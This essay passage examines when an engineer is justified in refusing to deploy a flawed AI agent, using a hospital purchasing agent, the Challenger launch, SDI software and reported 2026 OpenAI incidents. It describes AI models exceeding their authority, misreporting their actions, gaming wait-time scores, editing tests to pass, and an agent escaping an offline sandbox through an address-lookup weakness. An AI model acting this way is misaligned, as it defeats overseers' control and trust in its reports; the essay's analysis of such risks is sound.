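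Nobody intended the hospital's agent to split orders, but managers wrong patients if they know about this fault and still let the agent order scarce drugs alone, because they expose patients to an avoidable danger. The engineer's complicity therefore depends partly on what she has told the managers. If she reports the fault and they go ahead, she shares in the wrong by signing. If she signs without telling them, they have made an innocent mistake and most of the blame is hers.

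If only outcomes count, all this matters only through its effects. In the earlier calculation, if the engineer's successor dropped the checker, refusing led to more harmful orders over a year than staying on the project. Judged by outcomes, she should then stay and, if necessary, sign. Someone who wanted above all to avoid complicity might refuse anyway, keeping her conscience clear but exposing patients to more harmful orders. But if the engineer judged only by outcomes, managers could get her signature on almost anything by threatening to do something worse without her.

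Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, looks for a middle position. He worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, and he distrusts case-by-case predictions of outcomes because the person making them may be misinformed, biased or influenced by colleagues. He prefers rules that would have good results if everyone in a similar situation followed them. One of his rules is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. If an employee cannot uphold her principles because managers withhold information from her or never seriously consider alternatives, he thinks leaving is the safest default. He is writing about laboratories whose products might endanger everyone. The default is less convincing for a hospital engineer, because the hospital would lose much of its knowledge about the agent when she left.

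She can avoid much of the conflict by deciding separately whether to help with the work and whether to sign. Most of the extra harm in the calculation came from losing the checker, so she could finish the checker, hand over her tests, and still decline to sign. Outcomes are a good guide to whether she should help, but they can't make a misleading signature honest. She could instead sign an accurate statement that the agent splits orders in tests, that outside software holds those orders for review, and that she recommends deployment for gloves on that basis.

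### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

How much evidence an engineer needs depends on whether she has to show that a system is dangerous or its supporters have to show that it is safe. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, had to show that a launch would be dangerous, when its supporters should have had to show that it would be safe. Forecasters expected temperatures as low as 18°F (−8°C). The engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and let burning gas escape. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

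The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony about the long telephone conference that followed. The engineers had some evidence from the 53-degree flight, on which gas had got past the seals and left grease "black just like coal" around part of a joint. But gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and when someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

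Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. According to Boisjoly, a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Lund told the commission that he had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening, without noticing the change, he looked for proof that they would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held. An engineer held to that standard would have lost the argument even if he had known exactly what was about to happen.

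The 24 successful flights were also weaker evidence than Mulloy suggested. The formula used earlier for the agent's tests shows that 24 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12%. The rate in colder weather could be higher still, because none of those flights had been colder than 53°F.

A short calculation shows why a demand for proof is usually the wrong standard. Suppose that a month's delay would give the hospital time to find and fix a possible fault. Let p be the probability that the fault exists, h the harm it would do if the agent went live now, and c the harm caused by the delay. Deploying now causes p × h in expected harm, and waiting causes c. Waiting is better if p × h > c, or

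p > c/h

If the delay would harm one patient through ordinary purchasing mistakes and the fault would harm 50, waiting is better when the probability of the fault is above 2%. The engineer doesn't have to prove the fault exists, or even think it likely. But she needs evidence for the size of the harm as well as for the fault, because anyone could justify refusing any system by imagining a large enough harm.

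Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the launch approval, according to KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021). Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, since another manager signed all such documents. Either way, Thiokol faxed its approval from Utah. The commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision never learned of the engineers' continuing opposition, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. McDonald was right to refuse, but his reasons also needed to reach those officials.

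McDonald's later conduct bears on the dispute between De George and Davis. Twelve days after the accident, a NASA official told a closed hearing that Thiokol had had concerns but approved the launch. McDonald stood up at the back and said that the engineers had recommended against it. He could no longer save the crew, so on a strict reading of De George, his testimony could prevent little harm. Davis can explain it as a refusal to take part in a cover-up, while De George's defenders can answer that there were future crews to protect. Thiokol demoted McDonald but relented when a member of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. The new joints worked when flights resumed in 1988.

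McDonald and Boisjoly worked for the supplier and knew the history of the part they were worried about. The hospital engineer works for the customer and has seen much less of the model's history, so it would be even less reasonable to demand that she prove the model dangerous.

### Software that nobody could test

David Parnas objected to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a defence against nuclear missiles, before anyone had built it. Parnas, a computer scientist who had consulted on American military software for years, joined a panel advising on the project in 1985. He resigned on 28 June with eight essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He wrote that his conclusions were not political and that he had no general objection to weapons research.

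Parnas argued that no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before an attack. Engineers test even small changes to aircraft software extensively on the ground and in flight, and still find faults in combat. The missile-defence software would have to tell missiles from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know in advance, using a network that the attacker might have damaged, and the battle would be too short for anyone to repair the program. In a later paper, *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) added that the defence was meant to let the United States give up nuclear deterrence, which an untrustworthy system would not allow.

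Others on the project thought he had given up too soon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, they said the panel existed to explore such problems and try to solve them. Charles Seitz, another member, was not convinced either way about whether the system was feasible. Another reply at the time was that AT&T's software for electronic telephone switching was about as long as the proposed program and worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it as a whole. This shows that a full test beforehand isn't always necessary. But a telephone company can repair its software in service, and a dropped call does far less harm than a nuclear explosion.

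Parnas also listed the conditions under which he had seen software cope when some of its parts failed. He thought missile defence met none of them. Most of these conditions carry over easily to a hospital.

| Condition | Missile defence | Agent ordering gloves | Agent ordering scarce drugs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past experience shows which failures are likely | No | Yes, after a long parallel run | Partly; serious shortages are rare and differ from one another |
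| Failures of components are unlikely and independent | No | Yes, if an independent checker is reliable | Only with such a checker |
| The system has spare capacity | No | Yes, in reserve stock | No |
| Deadlines can slip | No | Usually | No |

Parnas's argument therefore gives the engineer no reason to refuse to deploy the agent for ordering gloves, since she can test it for three weeks without placing an order. The argument is much stronger against a system meant to manage supplies in a pandemic, because the hospital can't rehearse one. If managers planned to cut the reserve stock because they trusted the agent to always reorder in time, she would also be right to ask what justified that trust. Parnas had less to lose than most applied engineers, since he was a professor leaving a part-time panel, but his reasoning didn't depend on his having built any of the software.

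### OpenAI's threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for proof that it would harm a customer. The company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but held it back after internal tests, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Jain also said the bar was particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users.

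Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions, and an engineer configuring a purchasing agent faces the same trade-off. An agent that never gives up on finding gloves may be more likely to get around a spending limit.

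The decision supports an engineer who objects to an agent that exceeds its authority and hides it, because OpenAI, the developer of a leading model, treated those faults as sufficient reason not to release. It helps her much less in deciding how serious such faults must be to justify refusing, since OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original news report did not identify the evaluations.

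A released model can still have such faults. OpenAI released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the AISI simulations described earlier, that model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI could respond to a failed test by retraining the model, but a hospital engineer who sets a threshold has to decide what happens if the model never meets it.

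### Conditions for refusing a deployment

According to these arguments, whether an engineer is justified in refusing depends on how serious and reversible the harm would be, how good the evidence is, whether lesser measures would work, and what would happen if she refused. The table suggests how these considerations lead to different verdicts.

| | She may refuse | She must refuse | She should not refuse |
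|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than trivial | Serious and hard to reverse | Small and easy to reverse |
| Evidence | A specific suspicion she cannot yet resolve | Reasonable belief, or no realistic way to test something critical | General distrust of AI |
| Lesser measures | Doubtful or untried | Inadequate, or managers have rejected them | Available and adequate |
| What happens instead | Probably no worse | Not clearly worse | Clearly worse for the people affected |

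Refusal is permissible only if the engineer has everything in the first column, and obligatory only if she has everything in the second. Outright refusal is usually wrong if any entry in the last column applies, but even then she is not obliged to sign a false statement. When refusing would leave patients clearly worse off, she should help make the system safer and describe its faults accurately in whatever she signs.

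A fix that works in testing may still be weak evidence that a system is safe. Saunders ranks the evidence a developer could offer for a system's safety, from mathematical proof at the top to "vibes" at the bottom. Extensive tests that fail to produce dangerous behaviour rank fairly high. Patching observed dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause ranks well below that, and he considers it unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic. If the hospital engineer rewrites an instruction and the agent stops splitting orders in her tests, she has made that kind of patch. It may be good enough for ordering gloves if outside software limits the damage, but not for ordering scarce drugs.

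Whether a refusal is justified also depends on the engineer's motive. In a case published by the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an engineer threatens to report his company's waste disposal to the authorities unless it adopts his design, which has nothing to do with the waste. Even if the waste is a real problem, he is using it as leverage. A hospital engineer who delayed deploying a sound agent to win a bigger budget for her team would be doing much the same.

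### The purchasing agent

For gloves, dressings and other routine goods, the engineer should give conditional approval rather than refuse outright if managers accept the containment measures described earlier, including an independent checker. The few harmful orders that still got through would mostly be easy to correct. If managers reject the checker, she may refuse, because it is an inexpensive safeguard that would prevent most of the harm. If they want the agent to order scarce drugs on its own, she must refuse, even if a colleague will sign off.

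The strongest objection is that approving the agent for gloves makes it easier to extend its use to drugs. Once the hospital has paid for it and staff have moved to other work, managers may widen its permissions a little at a time, and they may not ask her to sign off again. Her approval should therefore name the goods it covers and lapse when the permissions change. If managers have ignored such limits before, she has good reason to doubt that conditional approval is a real alternative, and refusing at the start becomes permissible.

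### A triage tool whose absence costs lives

Suppose an emergency department wants a tool to help nurses decide which patients need treatment first. In tests, the underlying model tends to rate patients as less urgent when beds are scarce, apparently because this improves its score on waiting times. Each year 500 patients arrive needing immediate treatment, and the nurses alone miss 50 of them. The tool would catch 32 of those 50 but would wrongly downgrade 12 others whom the nurses would have caught.

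| Arrangement | Emergencies missed in a year |
|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 50 |
| Nurses and tool | 50 − 32 + 12 = 30 |
| Tool may raise a patient's urgency but not lower it | 50 − 32 = 18 |

These figures are hypothetical, but if they held, refusing outright would be wrong because it would leave 20 more emergencies undetected each year than deploying the tool as it is. The engineer should press for the version that can only raise urgency, although someone would have to check that it didn't send so many patients to the front that nurses stopped paying attention. If managers insist on the original tool, she should report the 12 downgrades and block the launch only if her test results are too unreliable to support the comparison.

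The strongest objection is that the 12 patients would have been safe without the tool, and nobody asked whether they would accept the risk. Saunders suggests that benefits might have to be ten times the harms to justify imposing a significant risk on others, and here the ratio is under three to one. But his rule is better suited to irreversible disasters than to a triage tool, which a hospital can switch off. The tool also lowers the chance that the department will miss an emergency from 10% to 6%, so an ordinary patient would have reason to accept it before falling ill.

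That answer fails if the downgrades fall on one group. Suppose 100 of the 500 patients are very old and all 12 downgraded patients are among them. If nurses miss the same share of every group, they would miss about 10 of these 100 on their own. The tool would catch 64% of those misses, leaving about 3.6, but its 12 downgrades would bring the total to nearly 16. Older patients would then be worse off so that others could be better off, and the engineer may refuse until managers remove the tool's ability to lower urgency.

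### A coding assistant with no outside access

Suppose a software team wants a coding assistant that runs on a machine without an internet connection. The model sometimes makes a failing test pass by changing the test instead of fixing the program. It can only propose changes, and a person reviews each one before it goes into the product. An engineer should not refuse to deploy this assistant merely because the model is misaligned, because the team can store the tests where the assistant can't edit them, reject bad changes and restore earlier versions.

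The strongest objection is that the assistant's code is released even if the assistant itself stays internal. A reviewer might approve code with a subtle flaw that later reaches thousands of users. Whether refusing is justified therefore depends on what the team is building. Refusing is harder to justify for an internal tool that books meeting rooms, but if the code controls infusion pumps, the engineer must withhold approval until people have tested it independently of the assistant.

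The isolation also needs testing. Mint describes an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline. On 20 September 2026, it used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. An ordinary coding assistant is probably much less capable than that agent, but the incident is a good reason for someone other than the assistant's builders to check that it has no outside access.

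### A flawed model whose only substitute has weaker safeguards

In the last case, the hospital engineer finds that the first model she tests sometimes exceeds its authority, at a rate its provider has published. Her managers reply that if she refuses, they will use the only other model they can afford. That model has no published tests, and its provider does little to stop it from obeying instructions hidden in suppliers' messages. If the managers mean it, and the first model would be acceptable with limits enforced from outside it, she should recommend it with those limits and state in writing why the substitute is worse, rather than refuse and leave the hospital with the substitute. If neither model is safe enough for the task and staff can go on ordering by hand, she must refuse both.

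The strongest objection to accepting the lesser evil is that anyone can defend a bad product by pointing to a worse one. Saunders finds this reasoning in the race between AI laboratories, where a laboratory does something that would otherwise be wrong because it believes the world would be better off if it won than if a competitor did. If every applied engineer accepted the lesser evil, providers would only have to beat the worst model on the market.

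Saunders would have laboratories check how close the race is, how much worse a rival's victory would be, and whether they have seriously tried the alternatives. The engineer can check her managers' threat in the same way, by asking whether they have a quotation for the second model, running her tests on both models, and finding out whether an older version of the first is still on sale. A newer model isn't always safer. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations, although AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. If the second model is the only alternative, she is justified in approving the first for this deployment and this task, but she has no reason to stop asking its provider to fix the fault.

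## What stops engineers from refusing

The hospital engineer may still sign even after concluding that she must refuse. Researchers who talk to software engineers mostly find people who notice risks but lack the power, time or security to act on them.

### What engineers tell researchers

*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes Alessia Vlasceanu's interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily named problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. Many described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. They worked under deadlines and commercial pressure, in organisations that rewarded speed over rigour and treated compliance as box-ticking. Vlasceanu said that raising concerns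 there "costs you professionally", and that more training for individual engineers would not make the difference.

Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb had reached a similar conclusion in "It's About Power" (2023), for which they surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, across five continents. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Insecurity about money or immigration status limited what they did about these concerns, as did their employers' incentives. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not get a problem resolved.

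Engineers also hold back in front of their colleagues. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what gives team members "license to critique", the sense that they may raise a concern at all. They recruited 16 people in four teams, three from two companies and one from an activist group. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game in which players combine a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or locusts, and discuss what could go wrong. In individual interviews afterwards, all but one of the participants compared the game with their usual discussions.

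Power relations within the team and people's ideas of what was "in scope" affected what they would criticise. The game broadened the conversation, but Widder and colleagues thought it was unlikely to change a product directly and more likely to help people find colleagues who shared their doubts. That could matter to the hospital engineer, whose refusal is stronger if the other qualified signatories join her. Her doubts about the model itself may also seem out of scope if managers call a meeting to discuss whether the purchasing agent connects properly to the ordering system.

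Interviews show how engineers understand their position, but they are poor evidence of how common each obstacle is. Engineers may remember being more worried than they were, or blame an employer when they chose to stay silent. Those who volunteer to discuss ethics probably care about it more than most. Many of the teams that Widder and colleagues approached were reluctant to give them access, so the teams that agreed may be unusually open. The Manchester announcement does not include the number of interviewees, and the researchers plan to test their findings in a larger survey.

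None of these studies focused on engineers who distrusted a model that another company had trained. Still, the Manchester and 2023 samples extended beyond AI laboratories to finance, manufacturing, contractors and non-profits, and deadlines and mortgages make it harder for engineers to refuse in much the same way, whether the fault began at their own company or elsewhere.

### How often ethical concerns end a project

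Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations abandon AI systems. They found 91 cases in a public database of AI incidents, and practitioners described 12 more in an anonymous survey. The reasons appear very different in the two sources. Each case could have more than one contributing factor, and the table gives ranges where the paper's own counts differ slightly.

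| Contributing factor | 91 public cases | 12 abandoned projects in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from people affected, staff or customers | 45–48 | 6 |
| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1 |
| Technical and development problems | 23–26 | 11 |
| Priorities and politics within the organisation | 3–10 | 8 |
| Cost, time and expertise | 4 | 6 |

The database collects reports of harm, so it was bound to contain many ethical concerns. In 85% of its cases, the organisation had already deployed the system. Most of the survey projects ended earlier, before outsiders had anything to complain about, and ethical concerns were never the only reason a project ended. Twelve projects are too few to support a percentage, and respondents chose which ones to report. But the survey is closer to the hospital engineer's position before launch.

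Respondents also described five projects that they thought should have been stopped but that their organisations continued. None of their objections to these projects was ethical, so managers sometimes override practical objections as well. One respondent warned that a system for extracting details from leases might invent some of them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

Development problems, which Chappidi and Singh define to include poor performance and unexpected behaviour, contributed to 11 of the 12 abandonments. Order-splitting would fit that category. The engineer may therefore get further by presenting it as a failed acceptance test, with an estimate of its cost, than as a matter of conscience. But managers may then treat it purely as a cost and decide that a few bad orders are cheaper than a delay, without considering patients.

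Even if engineers persuade their organisation to abandon a project, the work may still go ahead. Many respondents expected their organisations to return to an abandoned project, for example when there was "more time". Three said their organisations had found it cheaper or easier to outsource the work, which could leave their engineers relying on a system they had no part in building.

### Deadlines and decisions already made

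A deadline makes delay seem worse than it is. Everyone will notice if the manager responsible for the launch misses the date, while a harmful order may come months later, in another department, or never. If the hospital rewards her for launching on time and penalizes nobody if the agent fails later, she has good reason to treat an unanswered question as minor.

Deadlines also limit how much evidence an engineer can collect. The parallel run that could show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about three weeks. If the engineer receives the finished agent ten days before launch, she can run about 13,000 tasks. Even if none fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 13,000, or about 9 failures a month. She then has to sign with weaker evidence or be the person who delays the launch.

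Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests, and were told that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times first reported the warnings, and 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about them on 29 October, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

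Sometimes managers decide to deploy an agent before they consult the engineer. By the time the approval form reaches her, the hospital may have signed a contract with the provider, promised savings to its board and moved purchasing staff to other jobs. These steps make refusing harder, though none of them makes the agent safer. By then, managers want her help with the launch, and a refusal looks like an attempt to reopen a decision that belonged to someone else.

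Paperwork can also stop engineers from refusing. Few of Chappidi and Singh's respondents had used a formal process to decide whether to build a system at all. Chappidi and Singh also cite earlier research that found most responsible AI toolkits assume the organisation has already decided to build the system. On such a checklist, the engineer records how she reduced each risk, but there is no box for "do not deploy". Vlasceanu calls the wider pattern "compliance theatre". A completed form can satisfy an auditor even if the engineer who filled it in thought the system was unfit.

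### Responsibility divided among many people

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, and also criticised the habit of treating bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. Someone who defends the purchasing agent by saying that all models sometimes misbehave is making the same excuse.

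Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, compare excuses for leaving developers out of ethical decisions with what developers said in earlier studies. They conducted no new interviews, and their main argument is moral. They conclude that the excuses don't justify leaving developers out. They also find that developers feel responsible for more than their job descriptions cover, but lack a strong professional community that could examine their choices, and often work in places that make it hard to act on their values.

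The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed passed responsibility along the supply chain, and the same can happen inside one hospital. The engineer tested the connections and relied on the provider for the model. Her manager relied on her signature, the lawyers checked the contract, and the board saw that every form was complete. Each did a real job, but nobody judged whether this model should place these orders without a human check. The engineer is likely to feel that she is overstepping if she raises the question, because it isn't clearly part of anyone's job.

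Divided responsibility leaves an engineer with no obvious person to refuse to. If a steering group runs the project and its members change from month to month, she can explain her objection to every member without reaching anyone who has to answer it. Specialists who might once have received such objections now make up a smaller part of the field. Donig estimates in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that ethics-focused posts fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, as technical and compliance roles grew. The number of ethicists may have fallen much less than their share. A compliance officer can also receive a refusal, but may see the job as checking whether the form is complete.

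### Salary, shares and visas

An engineer who refuses faces the consequences herself, and quickly, while any benefit goes mostly to strangers. She could lose her job, or her manager could give her a poor review or leave her off the next project. In the United States, a foreign engineer on an H-1B work visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. That deadline can discourage her from refusing even if her employer never mentions her visa.

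Shares can tie staff to a company even after they leave. Employees of young technology companies often receive part of their pay as equity that vests, or becomes theirs, in stages, and they may be unable to sell it while the company is private. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, had expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

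A threat of this kind can work without anyone carrying it out, because people who sign and stay silent give the company nothing to punish. The hospital engineer probably owns no shares in her employer, so she does not face this pressure. But she probably has lower pay and fewer savings than a laboratory researcher, so a few months without work would be harder for her.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

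On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had spent months arguing that people must remain able to monitor AI models' reasoning. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

A Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account. Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed that companies avoid designs that let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Balesni circulated the proposal inside OpenAI, and by August he and others had written a similar one. Balesni says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. METR hired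 Greenblatt to help with its investigation, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others. They asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

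| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | Korbak was told it was how he communicated with METR; Balesni, that he spoke too much to outside safety groups; Wang, that she had accessed an executive's email | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information |
| Disappearing messages | Leaders cited them as a reason; Korbak calls them basic security practice | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the only reason |
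| The executive's email | Wang had asked for her access to end, opened one message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | An investigation found a "significant breach of trust" |
| Safety concerns | Korbak and Balesni believe these were the real reason | They played no part |

Korbak wrote that he received nothing in writing and no details of what he had done wrong, according to The Indian Express (2026). In a reply of 9 October, which the newspaper printed in full, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed with the three researchers about keeping models monitorable. The company told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator,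 according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but published no details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

According to Financial Express, the researchers said in an open letter on 8 October that they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms, and that OpenAI was making up procedures during an unprecedented investigation. If so, both sides could be partly right, because a researcher might break a rule that OpenAI considered clear while believing that her managers had approved her actions.

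Nobody has shown publicly that any of the three leaked confidential information, or which information OpenAI thinks they mishandled. Nor has anyone proved that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. The timing fits a genuine search for a leak, a pretext for removing critics, or a genuine search in which OpenAI suspected critics more readily than other staff. Balesni said that part of him wished it were only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. The company had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

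The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the researchers' fear that it would cut METR off has not come true. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the agreements weaker than the employee-level access Altman had promised, and notes that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Under one of these conditions, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps keep mistakes out of Apollo's reports, but if an employee's word is the only evidence, Apollo can't publish her concern without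 OpenAI's confirmation.

The three worked at a laboratory and lost their jobs after a dispute over information. They had not refused to deploy anything, but their case is still relevant to the hospital engineer because she too may need to talk to outsiders. If she sends her order-splitting results to the provider, or compares notes with an engineer at another hospital, she shares her employer's information. Unless the hospital has told her what she may send and to whom, managers who dislike her conclusions could object that she shared information to reach them.

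### How an unresolved dispute deters others

Colleagues who watch such a dispute don't know whether the dismissals were for a leak, an unapproved app, contact with auditors or too many awkward questions. A cautious employee will avoid all four, although her employer may object only to the first two. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, and no survey has measured how many of his former colleagues feel this way.

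An engineer may stay quiet even if she thinks retaliation is unlikely. Suppose she thinks that objecting to a launch would raise her chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points, and that losing her job would cost her $80,000. The expected cost of objecting is 0.05 × $80,000 = $4,000. If she reads about dismissals elsewhere and raises her estimate to 20 points, the expected cost rises to $16,000. She may raise her estimate even if her employer is as tolerant as before and she thinks the dismissed employees probably did something wrong.

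A denial does little to reduce that estimate, because a company that had retaliated would issue the same denial. A clear explanation of the rule and how it was broken would help more. But OpenAI says that it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects former employees as well as the company, and details of a suspected leak could themselves be secret. Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly with its specific concerns. Such a letter would have answered much of the complaint that the company was secretive towards them, but their former colleagues would still have had to guess what those concerns were.

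Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to speak, mostly anonymously. On 24 November, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions about unreleased models. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reports that researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to proceed and whether people could keep control, and that some employees feared leaders would put profits first. Axios included no response from executives to that fear, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

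In response to the wider criticism, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The Axios report is good evidence of disagreement inside the laboratories, but weaker evidence of intimidation. Employees might stay anonymous because they fear punishment for their views, or because their contracts forbid them to discuss unreleased products. An applied engineer would have no contact with most of these models before release, so such reports may be her only sign that their builders have doubts.

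### The employer's case

OpenAI has good reason to worry about secrets. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom it accuses of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that some employees had complained for years that the company's security was too lax, and came to think that leaders cared more about keeping up with competitors. A company in this position can't let every researcher decide alone what to tell outsiders. The hospital also has secrets, such as patients' records and negotiated prices, but the engineer can usually make her case without revealing them.

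Objections can also be mistaken. The people who spoke to Axios disagreed about whether to stop training, so no decision could have satisfied all of them. An engineer may misread a test, blame the model for a fault in her own instructions, or dislike AI in general and find reasons afterwards. If any one person can stop a product, the risk of a mistaken stop grows with the number of people who have that power. Suppose each engineer objects to 5% of sound systems, independently of the others. With n engineers, the chance that at least one objects to a sound system is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

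| Rule | Engineers | Sound systems stopped | Faulty systems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 3 | 14% | 88% |
| Two objections needed | 3 | 0.7% | 50% |
| One objection is enough | 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| Two objections needed | 10 | 9% | 99% |

With ten engineers, an employer has a strong argument for requiring a second objection, because the rule prevents most mistaken stops and lets through very few additional faulty systems. The same rule would be much worse for the hospital, which has only three qualified engineers and would miss half of the faulty systems under it. Real engineers also influence one another. If two of the hospital's three stay silent because they are afraid or assume someone else will speak, the third cannot get the second objection she needs.

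The harm done by a mistaken objection depends on what happens next. Managers are right to resist letting one engineer permanently cancel the purchasing agent, since the hospital could lose a useful product because she misread a spreadsheet. If her objection only delays the launch until someone competent has checked her evidence, a mistake means the hospital has to order by hand for a few days.

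## What the law protects

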